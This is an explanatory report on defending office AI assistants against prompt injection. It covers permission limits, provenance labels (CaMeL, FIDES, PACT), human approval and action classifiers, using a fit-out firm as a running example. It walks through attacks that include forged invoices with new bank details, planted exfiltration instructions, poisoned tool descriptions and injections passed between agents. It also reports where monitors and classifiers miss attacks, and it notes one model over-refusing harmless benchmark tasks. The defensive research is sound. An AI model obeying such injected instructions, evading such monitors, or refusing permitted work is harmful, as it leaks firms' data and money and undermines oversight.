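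If a model writes rules after reading untrusted text, that text can also influence the rules. The café email could ask the model to allow the quotes to be sent, as well as to send them. *Extending the Formalism* criticises Progent for this, because Progent uses tool results to update its rules. Progent's solver detects any update that widens permissions, but this protects the firm only if someone then rejects the harmful ones.

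Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Sapien*, a system from Google, by showing the rule-writing model only the user's request and the tools' documentation. They write that "an adversary-controlled policy is equivalent to no policy at all". Sapien's rules can still depend on what the assistant finds. If the user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, the rules can require the assistant to read the list of transactions first, then allow a payment only if the recipient and amount match a sender and amount on that list. The rules use values from the list, but text in the list cannot change the rules.

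The team assumed that an attacker had complete control of the assistant and checked whether the rules would allow any series of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. The rules blocked 93 to 95 percent of attacks on AgentDojo and 62 to 85 percent on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. The blocked attacks would fail however persuasive the injection was. This test is much harder than Progent's, so the figures look worse.

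Sapien assumes that the request is genuine and the tools' documentation is accurate. The Reprompt link broke the first assumption and the altered WhatsApp tool description broke the second, so the firm still needs to control how requests start and which tools it connects.

### Limits in current products

Several products let customers limit the assistant without building their own system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes sandboxes, one-time access to sensitive information and a "logged out" mode in which the assistant works without the user's credentials. An assistant comparing couriers could work in this mode, since it needs none of the firm's accounts.

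Some developers also stop their assistants from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already in a public index. An address an attacker builds to carry a client's details is almost certainly new, so the assistant wouldn't open it automatically. Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, lets users list the sites it may contact and the types of request it may send. Limiting the sites does more to prevent leaks than limiting the request types, because even a request to open a page can leak data.

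OpenAI introduced a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that in this mode ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An instruction to put a confidential price in a web address fails if the attacker's server never receives the request. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off deep research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files and limits images in its answers.

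The mode targets data leaks rather than prompt injections. A hostile instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The mode doesn't change memory or Codex's network access. In managed workspaces, connected apps can keep working, so the administrator has to decide which ones to allow. OpenAI advises against letting even a trusted app make changes that an attacker might be able to see. On personal and self-serve business accounts, users can switch the mode off for a single chat, so an attacker might first persuade someone to do that.

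OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. The fit-out firm could use it to read confidential contracts, but an assistant under these limits couldn't do the rest of the office work.

### How limits fail

Permissions tend to accumulate. Someone adds access for an urgent job, and nobody removes it because nothing breaks when it stays. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that accounts on cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Every three months, the firm can check its logs and remove any permissions the assistant hasn't used. It should keep those needed for rare but necessary jobs, such as year-end accounts.

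What an assistant has already read stays in its context window after a permission is taken away. If it opens a contract and then loses access to the folder, it still has the contract. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want the software to keep a record of the kinds of access a session has had until the context is discarded. Following Meta's Rule of Two, they would have it refuse any permission that would give the session all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or make changes.

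They also propose a limited budget for permissions beyond the assistant's basic set, with each permission using more of it as a session gets closer to that combination. The software multiplies the amount a permission uses by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the three properties the session already has. The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the software always refuses the third. The budget refills over time. The model receives these amounts and can choose a route that uses less of the budget. The researchers have not yet tested this proposal.

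Data can also leave through an allowed site, as it did through an approved Microsoft address in EchoLeak. If the firm allows a popular file-sharing site, an attacker can open an account there and have the assistant upload contracts to it. A network limit wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp from leaking emails, because the hidden copies went out through the same mail service as the genuine messages. The firm should limit the account or recipient as well as the site, and restrict DNS lookups, which can leak data even when every web page is blocked.

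Tools that seem harmless separately can be dangerous together. Reading contracts and editing the shared folder each look like internal work, but an assistant that can do both can leak a contract if subcontractors can read that folder. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines the same problem across several assistants in one organisation. If the firm adds a second assistant, it should check what the two could do together, including through files that one writes and the other reads.

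### What tight limits cost

Critics object that an assistant with tight limits can't do the work people bought it for, and there is good evidence for this. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 60 tasks in which the assistant had to change its plan along the way. In one, a website emails a login code, so the assistant has to open the inbox during a purchase. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning.

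With no attack and no defence, GPT-4o completed 53 percent of the tasks. It completed 8 percent with a tool filter, 7 percent with Progent and none with CaMeL. The filter removed tools that looked unnecessary at the start but turned out to be essential. Progent's rules became less accurate over long tasks until they blocked almost every useful tool. Progent kept the attack success rate below 2 percent of test cases, but this is easier when the assistant can do almost nothing.

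These tests may exaggerate how many fewer tasks an assistant would complete in an office. The models are old, and the researchers told the assistants to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, whereas the fit-out firm's manager could answer a question or approve an extra tool. The choice of model also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 25 percent of the tasks with Progent and 52 percent without it.

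Limits that follow the task can reduce the assistant's completion rate much less. Tiffany and colleagues report that Sapien stayed within a few percent of the unrestricted assistant's completion rate, even though Toolathlon's tasks are long. For a request such as "complete the items on my to-do list", Sapien waits until the assistant has fetched the list before it writes the rules for those items. This avoids granting every tool in advance, but the user then has to be sure that outsiders can't add to the list. *PRISM* learns a set of roles from past tasks and picks one for each new task based on its description. It cut the damage a hijacked assistant could do to 15.9 percent of what full access would allow, and the assistant still completed 78.2 percent of tasks.

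The firm can get much of this benefit from its four fixed sets of permissions. When a request doesn't fit any of them, the manager can add one tool for that request or do the step by hand. The firm should also count how often the software blocks legitimate work, because staff who find the assistant too restrictive may paste the same contracts into a personal chatbot with no limits.

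## Tracking where information came from

A rule that lets the assistant email only the firm's contacts doesn't distinguish between an email the office manager asked for and one prompted by a stranger's message. To tell them apart, the software needs a record of where the request and each value in it came from, known as provenance. Defences that use provenance differ greatly in strength. In the weakest, developers give the model hints about the source of each text and rely on the model to use them. In the strongest, the planning model never sees outside text, and ordinary code checks the origin of each value before a tool runs.

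### Marking outside text

Spotlighting changes outside text so the model can recognise it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Delimiting puts special marks before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character. Encoding converts the whole text into a standard code a capable model can decode. In each version, the standing instructions explain the change and tell the model not to obey any instructions in that text.

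Researchers planted an instruction to reply with a single keyword in 1,000 documents. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction in 50 to 60 percent of the documents it summarised. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to about 3 percent, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well with it.

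The models and attacks in those tests are now old. An attacker who learns which delimiters a system uses can write them into the hostile text. Delimiters also had no effect on average in Lee and colleagues' 2026 tests. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), spotlighting works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection. If so, the model isn't really tracking where the text came from, and an attacker may find wording that still works when its tokens are broken up.

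### Training the model to rank its sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared language models to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. It proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. OpenAI now ranks its own system messages first, then the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally tool results. A supplier's email therefore has the lowest rank, because it reaches the model through the mail tool.

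In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to follow this order. During training, an attacker model kept revising its messages to try to mislead GPT-5 Mini. When people then attacked the trained model, adapting to its responses, it kept to the higher-ranking instruction 88.2 percent of the time, up from 63.8 percent before training. About 12 percent of these attacks still succeeded, even though the model had reached the top of an internal test with fixed injections.

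Models vary widely in this ability. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, and their overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent. On average, the models upheld the operator's instructions in 84.6 percent of conflicts with the user, but upheld the user's request in 69.6 percent of conflicts with text from a tool. Several models resisted instructions to take unauthorised actions better than instructions to change the facts or the language of an answer. The fit-out firm's assistant might therefore refuse to forward a contract but still repeat a planted falsehood about a courier.

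*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes building source tracking into the model's architecture. The application would supply the origin of each passage as a separate signal, and added components would use that signal as the model writes. With all of these methods, the model that chooses the next action still reads the hostile text, so none of them can guarantee that it won't follow instructions in that text.

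### Separating planning from reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but is never given outside text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text instead. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose the office manager asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes one, the controller stores it as VAR2, and the privileged model sends the controller a command to display VAR2. The privileged model receives only the two names, so an instruction in the email can't lead it to call a tool. It may also receive an answer from the quarantined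 model if the controller can check that answer against a fixed list of options, such as "invoice" or "enquiry".

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is hard to build, and one mistake that lets outside text through to the privileged model removes the protection. The user also still reads the summary, which can contain a phishing message. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness. When the privileged model uses the quarantined model to find a client's address in meeting notes, hostile text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. A document meant for the client then goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model's plan was correct.

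The separation also limits what the assistant can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper in which 11 researchers openly accept this limit. Their designs protect an assistant by preventing it from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

### CaMeL and the invoice

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It keeps the two models and adds a check on the values that pass between them. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it was the first defence against prompt injection he had seen that claimed to provide strong guarantees.

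Suppose the manager asks the assistant to pay the timber supplier's latest invoice if it matches the accepted quote. The email with the invoice also gives new bank details.

**Plan.** The planning model sees the manager's request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
email   = find_latest_invoice("timber supplier")
invoice = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", email)
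quote   = look_up_accepted_quote("timber supplier")
if invoice.amount == quote.amount:
    pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

Software runs the program line by line. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the email and returns an amount and an account number. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the firm's contracts, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no step that sends contracts.

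The software labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. A value derived from another inherits its label. The account number therefore carries the label "outside email", even though the firm's own quarantined model extracted it.

**Policy check.** Before the payment tool runs, ordinary code compares the labels with the firm's policy.

| Value | Label | What the policy requires | Result |
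|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Manager's request | The manager must name the supplier | Pass |
| Amount | Outside email | An email may supply it if it matches the accepted quote | Pass |
| Account number | Outside email | It must come from the supplier register | Fail |

The payment stops, and the manager can then ring the supplier about the new details. The attacker can't get round this check by rewording the email, because the code reads only the label.

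A better program would take the account number from the register. The assistant would then pay the old account, which is the right one if the email is forged. It should still report that the two numbers differ, since a supplier that really has changed banks would otherwise be waiting for its money.

### When the register is wrong

Now suppose the same forged email arrived a month earlier, and the manager believed it and typed the new number into the register. When the assistant prepares the next payment, it looks up the number there. The software labels the number "supplier register", the policy accepts it, and the money goes to the thief.

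The label accurately recorded where the software found the number, but not how the number had got there, and no label can show that a number is correct. The register should therefore store each entry's history, including the document it came from, who entered it and who confirmed it by phone. The policy can then reject any entry without a confirmed call, but the payment still goes through if the manager records a call that never took place or rings the number in the forged email.

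The same limit applies to tools. A signature identifies a tool's publisher but not the source of the values the tool returns. CaMeL's planning model also relies on tool descriptions, so an attacker who can change a description can influence the plan.

### Tasks that CaMeL can't complete

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo's simulated tasks while giving strong guarantees against unintended actions and data leaks. Later tests, including those in the ToolFence and AgentDyn papers, have mostly confirmed CaMeL's security but found that it fails many normal tasks.

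In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If an invoice refers to a revised quote in another folder, an ordinary assistant can open that folder, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already includes that step. The planning model also needs to know the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers had to add the formats to the tool descriptions.

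A firm also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If they are too strict, the manager will keep getting requests to approve exceptions and may start approving them without checking.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that is less rigid than CaMeL. CaMeL writes its whole program at the start, whereas FIDES chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data under a name and shows the planning model only that name. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats both systems as versions of Willison's two-model design.

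Each item has one label for integrity, which concerns who could have written it, and another for confidentiality, which concerns who may read it. When the assistant combines items x and y, the software works out the new labels as follows:

writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

When two items are combined, anyone who could have written either one could have influenced the result, and only people allowed to read both may read it. Suppose the manager, a director and a client may read a contract, while the manager, the director and an estimator may read a price list. Only the manager and the director may read a summary of both, so the software refuses to email it to the client.

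FIDES can also let the planning model see a very short answer. To find out whether an email asks for a meeting, the planning model can have the quarantined model answer only yes or no. A hostile email can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. The firm then has to decide which actions may depend on such an answer, since adding a calendar entry is probably safe but making a payment may not be.

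An undefended assistant using GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks on AgentDojo. Hiding untrusted data behind names reduced this to 21, and adding the policy checks reduced it to zero. The table shows the share of normal tasks completed without an attack.

| Tasks | No defence | Labels and policy checks only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
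| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Hiding untrusted text from the planning model helps because, once that text enters the model's context window, it taints everything the model does next, and the policy then blocks most useful actions. Many of the banking tasks failed by design, because the user asks the assistant to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. A request to "deal with this bill" would fail at the fit-out firm for the same reason, so the manager would have to name the supplier and ask for a payment.

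The researchers labelled as untrusted only the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks used. A real defender doesn't know in advance where an attack will appear and has to label more fields as untrusted, which would probably block more tasks. FIDES reduces task completion less with stronger models. With FIDES, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, compared with 41 percent for GPT-4o.

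FIDES doesn't protect the content of a summary. If an email contains an instruction to leave a price rise out of the summary, the quarantined model may follow it, and the policy will still let the assistant send the summary.

### Different rules for different values

One tool call can contain some values that should come from the user and others that may come from anywhere. If the manager asks the assistant to summarise a courier's web page and email the summary to a director, the text has to be based on the page, but the recipient should never be taken from it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance methods, recommends tracing where each value came from.

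*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a system built around this distinction. PACT gives each value a role, such as destination, command, password or content. Each role requires a minimum level of trust, and a value built from several sources gets the level of the least trusted one. An account number is a destination, so it needs a trusted source, while the body of an email is content and can come from a web page.

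Fan and colleagues seem unfair to CaMeL and FIDES when they argue that both make one decision for the whole call. Costa and colleagues describe a rule for FIDES that requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted message text, and Willison's account of CaMeL includes a policy that checks only the recipient. PACT's main contribution is a standard set of roles that software can assign automatically, so a firm doesn't have to write every rule by hand.

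On the three strongest of five models, PACT and CaMeL both blocked every attack in AgentDojo. Assistants completed 38 to 46 percent of normal tasks with PACT, 29 to 31 percent with CaMeL, and 46 to 60 percent with no defence. The undefended assistants already resisted 89 to 96 percent of the attacks, so this was not a hard test of security.

The labels are the weak point. On 20 real MCP tools, PACT's automatic method identified the source of a value correctly 77.4 percent of the time and its role 87.1 percent of the time. Too little trust in a value blocks legitimate work, and too much can let an attack through. In a controlled test with correct labels, discarding the sources recorded in earlier steps reduced the share of attacks blocked from 100 to 80 percent. The firm's mail, file and register tools should therefore attach the label when they fetch the data, so that the source does not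 have to be inferred later.

### Influence is not command

Some defences estimate how much outside text influenced an action without using labels. One method removes each source from the context window in turn and measures how much less likely the model is to propose the same action. If removing outside text lowers that likelihood more than removing the user's request does, the method treats the action as a likely attack.

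*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, August 2026) identified a basic problem with this approach. Suppose a user asks an assistant to transfer money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the assistant has to get it from a banking tool. The tool's result then strongly influences the transfer, but the user chose the recipient.

The researchers built two versions of each of 24 cases in which the user had authorised an action. The versions differed only in whether the user or a legitimate tool supplied a necessary value, which was the same in both. When the value came from the tool, the action scored as more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both of the models that calculated the scores. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the action with one the user hadn't authorised.

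Adjusting the alarm threshold can't solve this. When the threshold was high enough to avoid every false alarm, the method missed 75 percent of unauthorised actions with one scoring model and 62.5 percent with the other. At the usual threshold, the first model flagged 75 percent of the unauthorised actions but also 62.5 percent of the authorised ones.

Finished defences had similar trouble. AgentWatcher has a language model judge the influential text. In a separate test of 200 attacks, it cut the attack success rate from 16 percent to zero but also cut the share of user tasks completed from 60 to 28 percent. AttriGuard checks whether the assistant would make the same tool call with the outside text weakened. It blocked 47 percent of authorised actions and 36 percent of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It did better when the assistant could continue after a block.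 In 14 natural tasks with conflicting outside text, AttriGuard reduced the unauthorised outcome from 24 to 3 percent of runs.

The 24 cases were artificial, so these percentages don't predict how many false alarms an office would get. But the firm's assistant routinely looks up account numbers, prices and addresses, and a defence that treats outside influence as suspicious will keep flagging this work. Labels cause the same false alarms if the policy blocks every call that depends on a tool result. The policy has to specify which source may set which value, as in the invoice example.

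### Passing work between assistants

Labels can get lost when one assistant hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three assistants, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The user asked for a Slack message to a colleague summarising the applicants, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

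The first assistant and the coordinator safely treated the planted text as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its written request to the messaging assistant. That assistant treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email.

The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, divides each request into a written instruction and a set of named values. The receiving assistant's planning model can read the instruction. It can use the values, which keep their labels, but cannot read them. Software rejects any instruction that includes text from a tool.

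The test of the extension used a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several assistants, with 949 attack cases per model. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each assistant, and zero with the extension. The table gives the undefended attack success rate and the share of normal tasks completed.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, CaMeL on each assistant | Tasks, multi-CaMeL |
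|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 28% | 13% | 7% |

Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised the benchmark. Its task figures therefore cover only the 45 tasks without refusals. Across all 97 tasks, it completed 69 percent without a defence and 53 percent with multi-CaMeL.

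The two strongest models lost the fewest tasks under multi-CaMeL, but they also had the least to gain from it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, so it lost a fifth of its tasks for no measured benefit. Multi-CaMeL may still be worth using, because the attacks tested were fixed and a determined attacker would keep adapting. Its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising a new attack.

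Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without any policies on values, so the zero shows only that outside text didn't add steps to a plan. The forged account number would have passed. Outside text can still decide between steps already in the plan, such as paying or not paying. The label-tracking software also has a known gap. If an untrusted email determines which branch of the program runs, a value that depends on that choice can wrongly keep a trusted label.

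The firm has only one assistant. If it adds a second to handle payments, the first should send it the invoice details as labelled values and never paste the supplier's email into a request.

### Labels on memory

Saving a note for a later session is similar to handing work to another assistant, because the label has to stay with the information. When a tool saves data, FIDES already gives that data the combined label of the call, the values in the call and everything the tool read.

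The assistant's note about the forged March email, which gave a new address for the timber supplier, would carry the label "outside email" with the date and sender. When the manager asks the assistant in May to send the supplier a client's drawings, the software loads the label with the note. The policy requires the recipient's address to come from the manager's request or the contact list, so the email doesn't go out. This would work even if the rules on what the assistant may store had failed to keep the address out of memory.

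A false note can also influence the plan, so the software should load only trusted notes into the planning model's context window. It should store the rest in variables that the model can refer to by name, as FIDES does with tool results. The assistant then can't easily plan around useful information from outside sources, such as a supplier's delivery days.

If the assistant summarizes a whole session in one note, a single outside email makes the entire note untrusted, including the preferences the manager stated. The assistant should instead save each fact separately with its own source. Otherwise, the manager may have to confirm so many notes that the labels stop being useful.

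The record of a note's source should be kept after someone confirms the note. PACT has a suitable method, in which a trusted check raises a value's level of trust for one role while the original source stays on record. If the manager rings the supplier and confirms the address, the assistant could use it for orders and drawings but not as proof of new bank details. If the confirmation later turns out to be mistaken, the firm can still find every note that came from the same email.

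Notes from before the firm introduced labels have no recorded source. The software should treat them as outside text until the manager confirms them.

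## Reviewing actions before they take effect

An action can stay within every limit, use only properly labelled values and still do harm. For example, the fit-out firm's assistant could tell the timber supplier, who is on the contact list, when to expect payment and reveal a rival's prices in the same message. Reviewing the message before it is sent can catch this.

### Which actions to send to a person

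A manager who had to approve all 40 consequential actions the assistant takes each day would soon stop reading them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which the software blocks actions on a forbidden list, allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The sorting depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage a mistake would do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's ordinary scope.

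It also helps to ask the person only about things they know. The manager knows whether a client requested drawings, but still has to make a phone call to check whether an account number belongs to the timber supplier.

### What the request has to show

In the WhatsApp demonstration, the confirmation box hid the stolen chats beyond its right-hand edge. Even a box that shows the whole message can leave out evidence the user needs to judge the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices. A hostile note leads the assistant to copy the full invoice rows into a report. The assistant then asks to send the report to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

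The researchers showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, in one of four designs.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact values in the tool call | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those values, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
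| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more evidence. The last two designs showed the same facts, and with 20 people per design, the difference between their results could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either design.

The software has to show the person the recipient, amount and data from the tool call itself, because a hijacked model could describe a stolen contract as a delivery note. Approval should cover only the values the person saw, so the software should ask again if any of them change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether the action can be undone.

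A request from the firm's assistant to email a quote to a new client might look like this:

| The manager sees | The software gets it from |
|---|---|
| "Send the café owner our quote" | The manager's own message, word for word |
| The full email address, marked as new to the firm | The tool call and the sent folder |
| The attached quote, opened at its first page | The file that the tool would send |
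| "This file contains prices from another client's contract" | The record of what the assistant read to make the file |
| "You can't recall this email" | A fixed note for the email tool |

The fourth line is the most useful and the easiest to get wrong. If the software's record is incomplete, the line could falsely reassure the manager, so it should include a link to the contract and a note of any missing information.

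### How habit erodes attention

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, used to ask for approval before most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did programming work without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, they were asked to approve a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

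Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing human approval with a classifier, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. But other evidence also suggests people approve too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40 and 67 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, depending on the set-up. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of assistants mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the assistant act without asking.

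People are also bad at noticing that an assistant has been hijacked. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with assistants the researchers had secretly compromised. The researchers then asked them whether anything had seemed unusual. Among those who had seen only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6 percent answered "yes" or "unsure". A constant reminder raised this to 20 percent, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25 percent.

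The alert worked best when checking was easy. It raised the detection rate from about 10 to 50 percent in a web search task, but only from 9 to 15 percent in the email task. Many people who missed the attack trusted the assistant more after the warnings, which they took as a sign of a careful product. Attackers can also write their messages to mislead the person who approves the action.

A reviewer's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have missed something. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing a programming assistant, and those who missed hidden defects were often highly confident.

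People seem to read plans more carefully than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, though many of those rejections are probably about quality rather than safety. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, studied 48 people and found that reviewing plans was associated with fewer problematic actions, but helped less in stopping such actions once they were visible. For an unusual job with many steps, the firm could have the manager approve the plan first, and have the assistant still ask about any payment or outside email the plan didn't specify.

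### Two places for a classifier

A classifier can inspect data before it enters the context window or actions before they take effect. Auto mode does both. A detector scans each tool result, and if the text looks like an injection, the software adds a warning before the model reads it. A second model then judges proposed actions that no fixed rule has already allowed.

The second model, a classifier, receives only the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results so that an attacker's text can't reach the classifier, and removes the assistant's explanations so that a hijacked assistant can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. This also prevents the classifier from tracing where a value came from, so the firm would still need provenance labels to catch a forged account number.

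To cause a harmful action, an attack has to get past the incoming detector and make the main model issue a tool call that the outgoing classifier classifies as something the user wanted. If the incoming detector missed 32 percent of attacks and the outgoing classifier missed 5.7 percent, 1.8 percent would pass both, provided the misses were independent. They may not be, because a request that looks like normal business can get past both. An attack that only biases the assistant's advice needs no tool call, so the outgoing classifier cannot stop it.

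Anthropic built the outgoing classifier in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower check reconsiders what the filter blocked.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blocked, of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's assistants | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed, of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed, of 1,000 artificial attempts to exfiltrate data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

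The slower check removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. At the firm, the classifier could treat "deal with the café job" as permission to send the café's contract to a subcontractor.

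Anthropic later gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether code was being sent to a public place. The classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks created by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12 to 7 percent.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer checked the other 720. It rejected seven. The assistant found a safer way to continue after four rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer caught 90 percent of artificial cases in which the assistant overstepped its instructions, but testers found ways to mislead it, and OpenAI warns against treating it as a guarantee.

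### Actions that look the same but aren't

A classifier that reads only the text of an action can miss what the action does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old files before rebuilding a program. The command deletes only temporary files in one project, but deletes the source code in another where someone has changed the build instructions.

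Caper is a system that runs each command in an isolated container and reports which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A language model compares these effects with the user's task, and if it rejects them, the software restores the earlier state. On a benchmark with harmful behaviour hidden inside tools, 7.8 percent of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35 percent for the six existing systems tested. Caper blocked 1 percent of harmless tasks that used the same commands.

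A firm can't undo an email or a payment once it has gone out. But its software can make each edit to a shared file on a copy and compare the two versions. It can also open an attachment and inspect the contents before sending it.

Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that records what each file was made from. They blocked actions that the monitor flagged or had too little information to judge. This reduced harmful outcomes from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one small model. The number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. When some records were missing, the same policy reduced completion of harmless tasks to 77 percent, so this kind of monitor needs thorough logs.

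### A detector built for email

In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (September 2026), Hashmi, Patel and Yin tested a detector that checks both an email's wording and whether it calls for an action the user didn't request. They trained it largely on LLMail-Inject, a collection of about 460,000 emails from a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant, and also tested it on several other collections.

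They summarised the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This detector averaged 0.406 across five collections when set to raise few false alarms, compared with 0.216 for the best of five published detectors. A perfect detector scores 1.

The average obscures a severe trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. In its more sensitive setting, the detector caught every attack from an NVIDIA collection of simulated attacks on assistants, but flagged 28 percent of harmless texts chosen because they resemble attacks. In the strict setting, it flagged 2 percent of those texts but caught only 2.3 percent of the NVIDIA attacks. GPT-4.1 mini, an older general-purpose model, caught 75 percent of the NVIDIA attacks with about as few false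 alarms as the strict setting, but it required a model call for every email.

Attackers' methods also change. The contest had two phases, and the team trained a simpler classifier to predict which emails would fully achieve the attacker's goal. It scored 0.167 when the team split the emails at random between training and testing, but zero when they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second. A supplier's results from a random split may therefore overstate how well a detector will handle future attacks.

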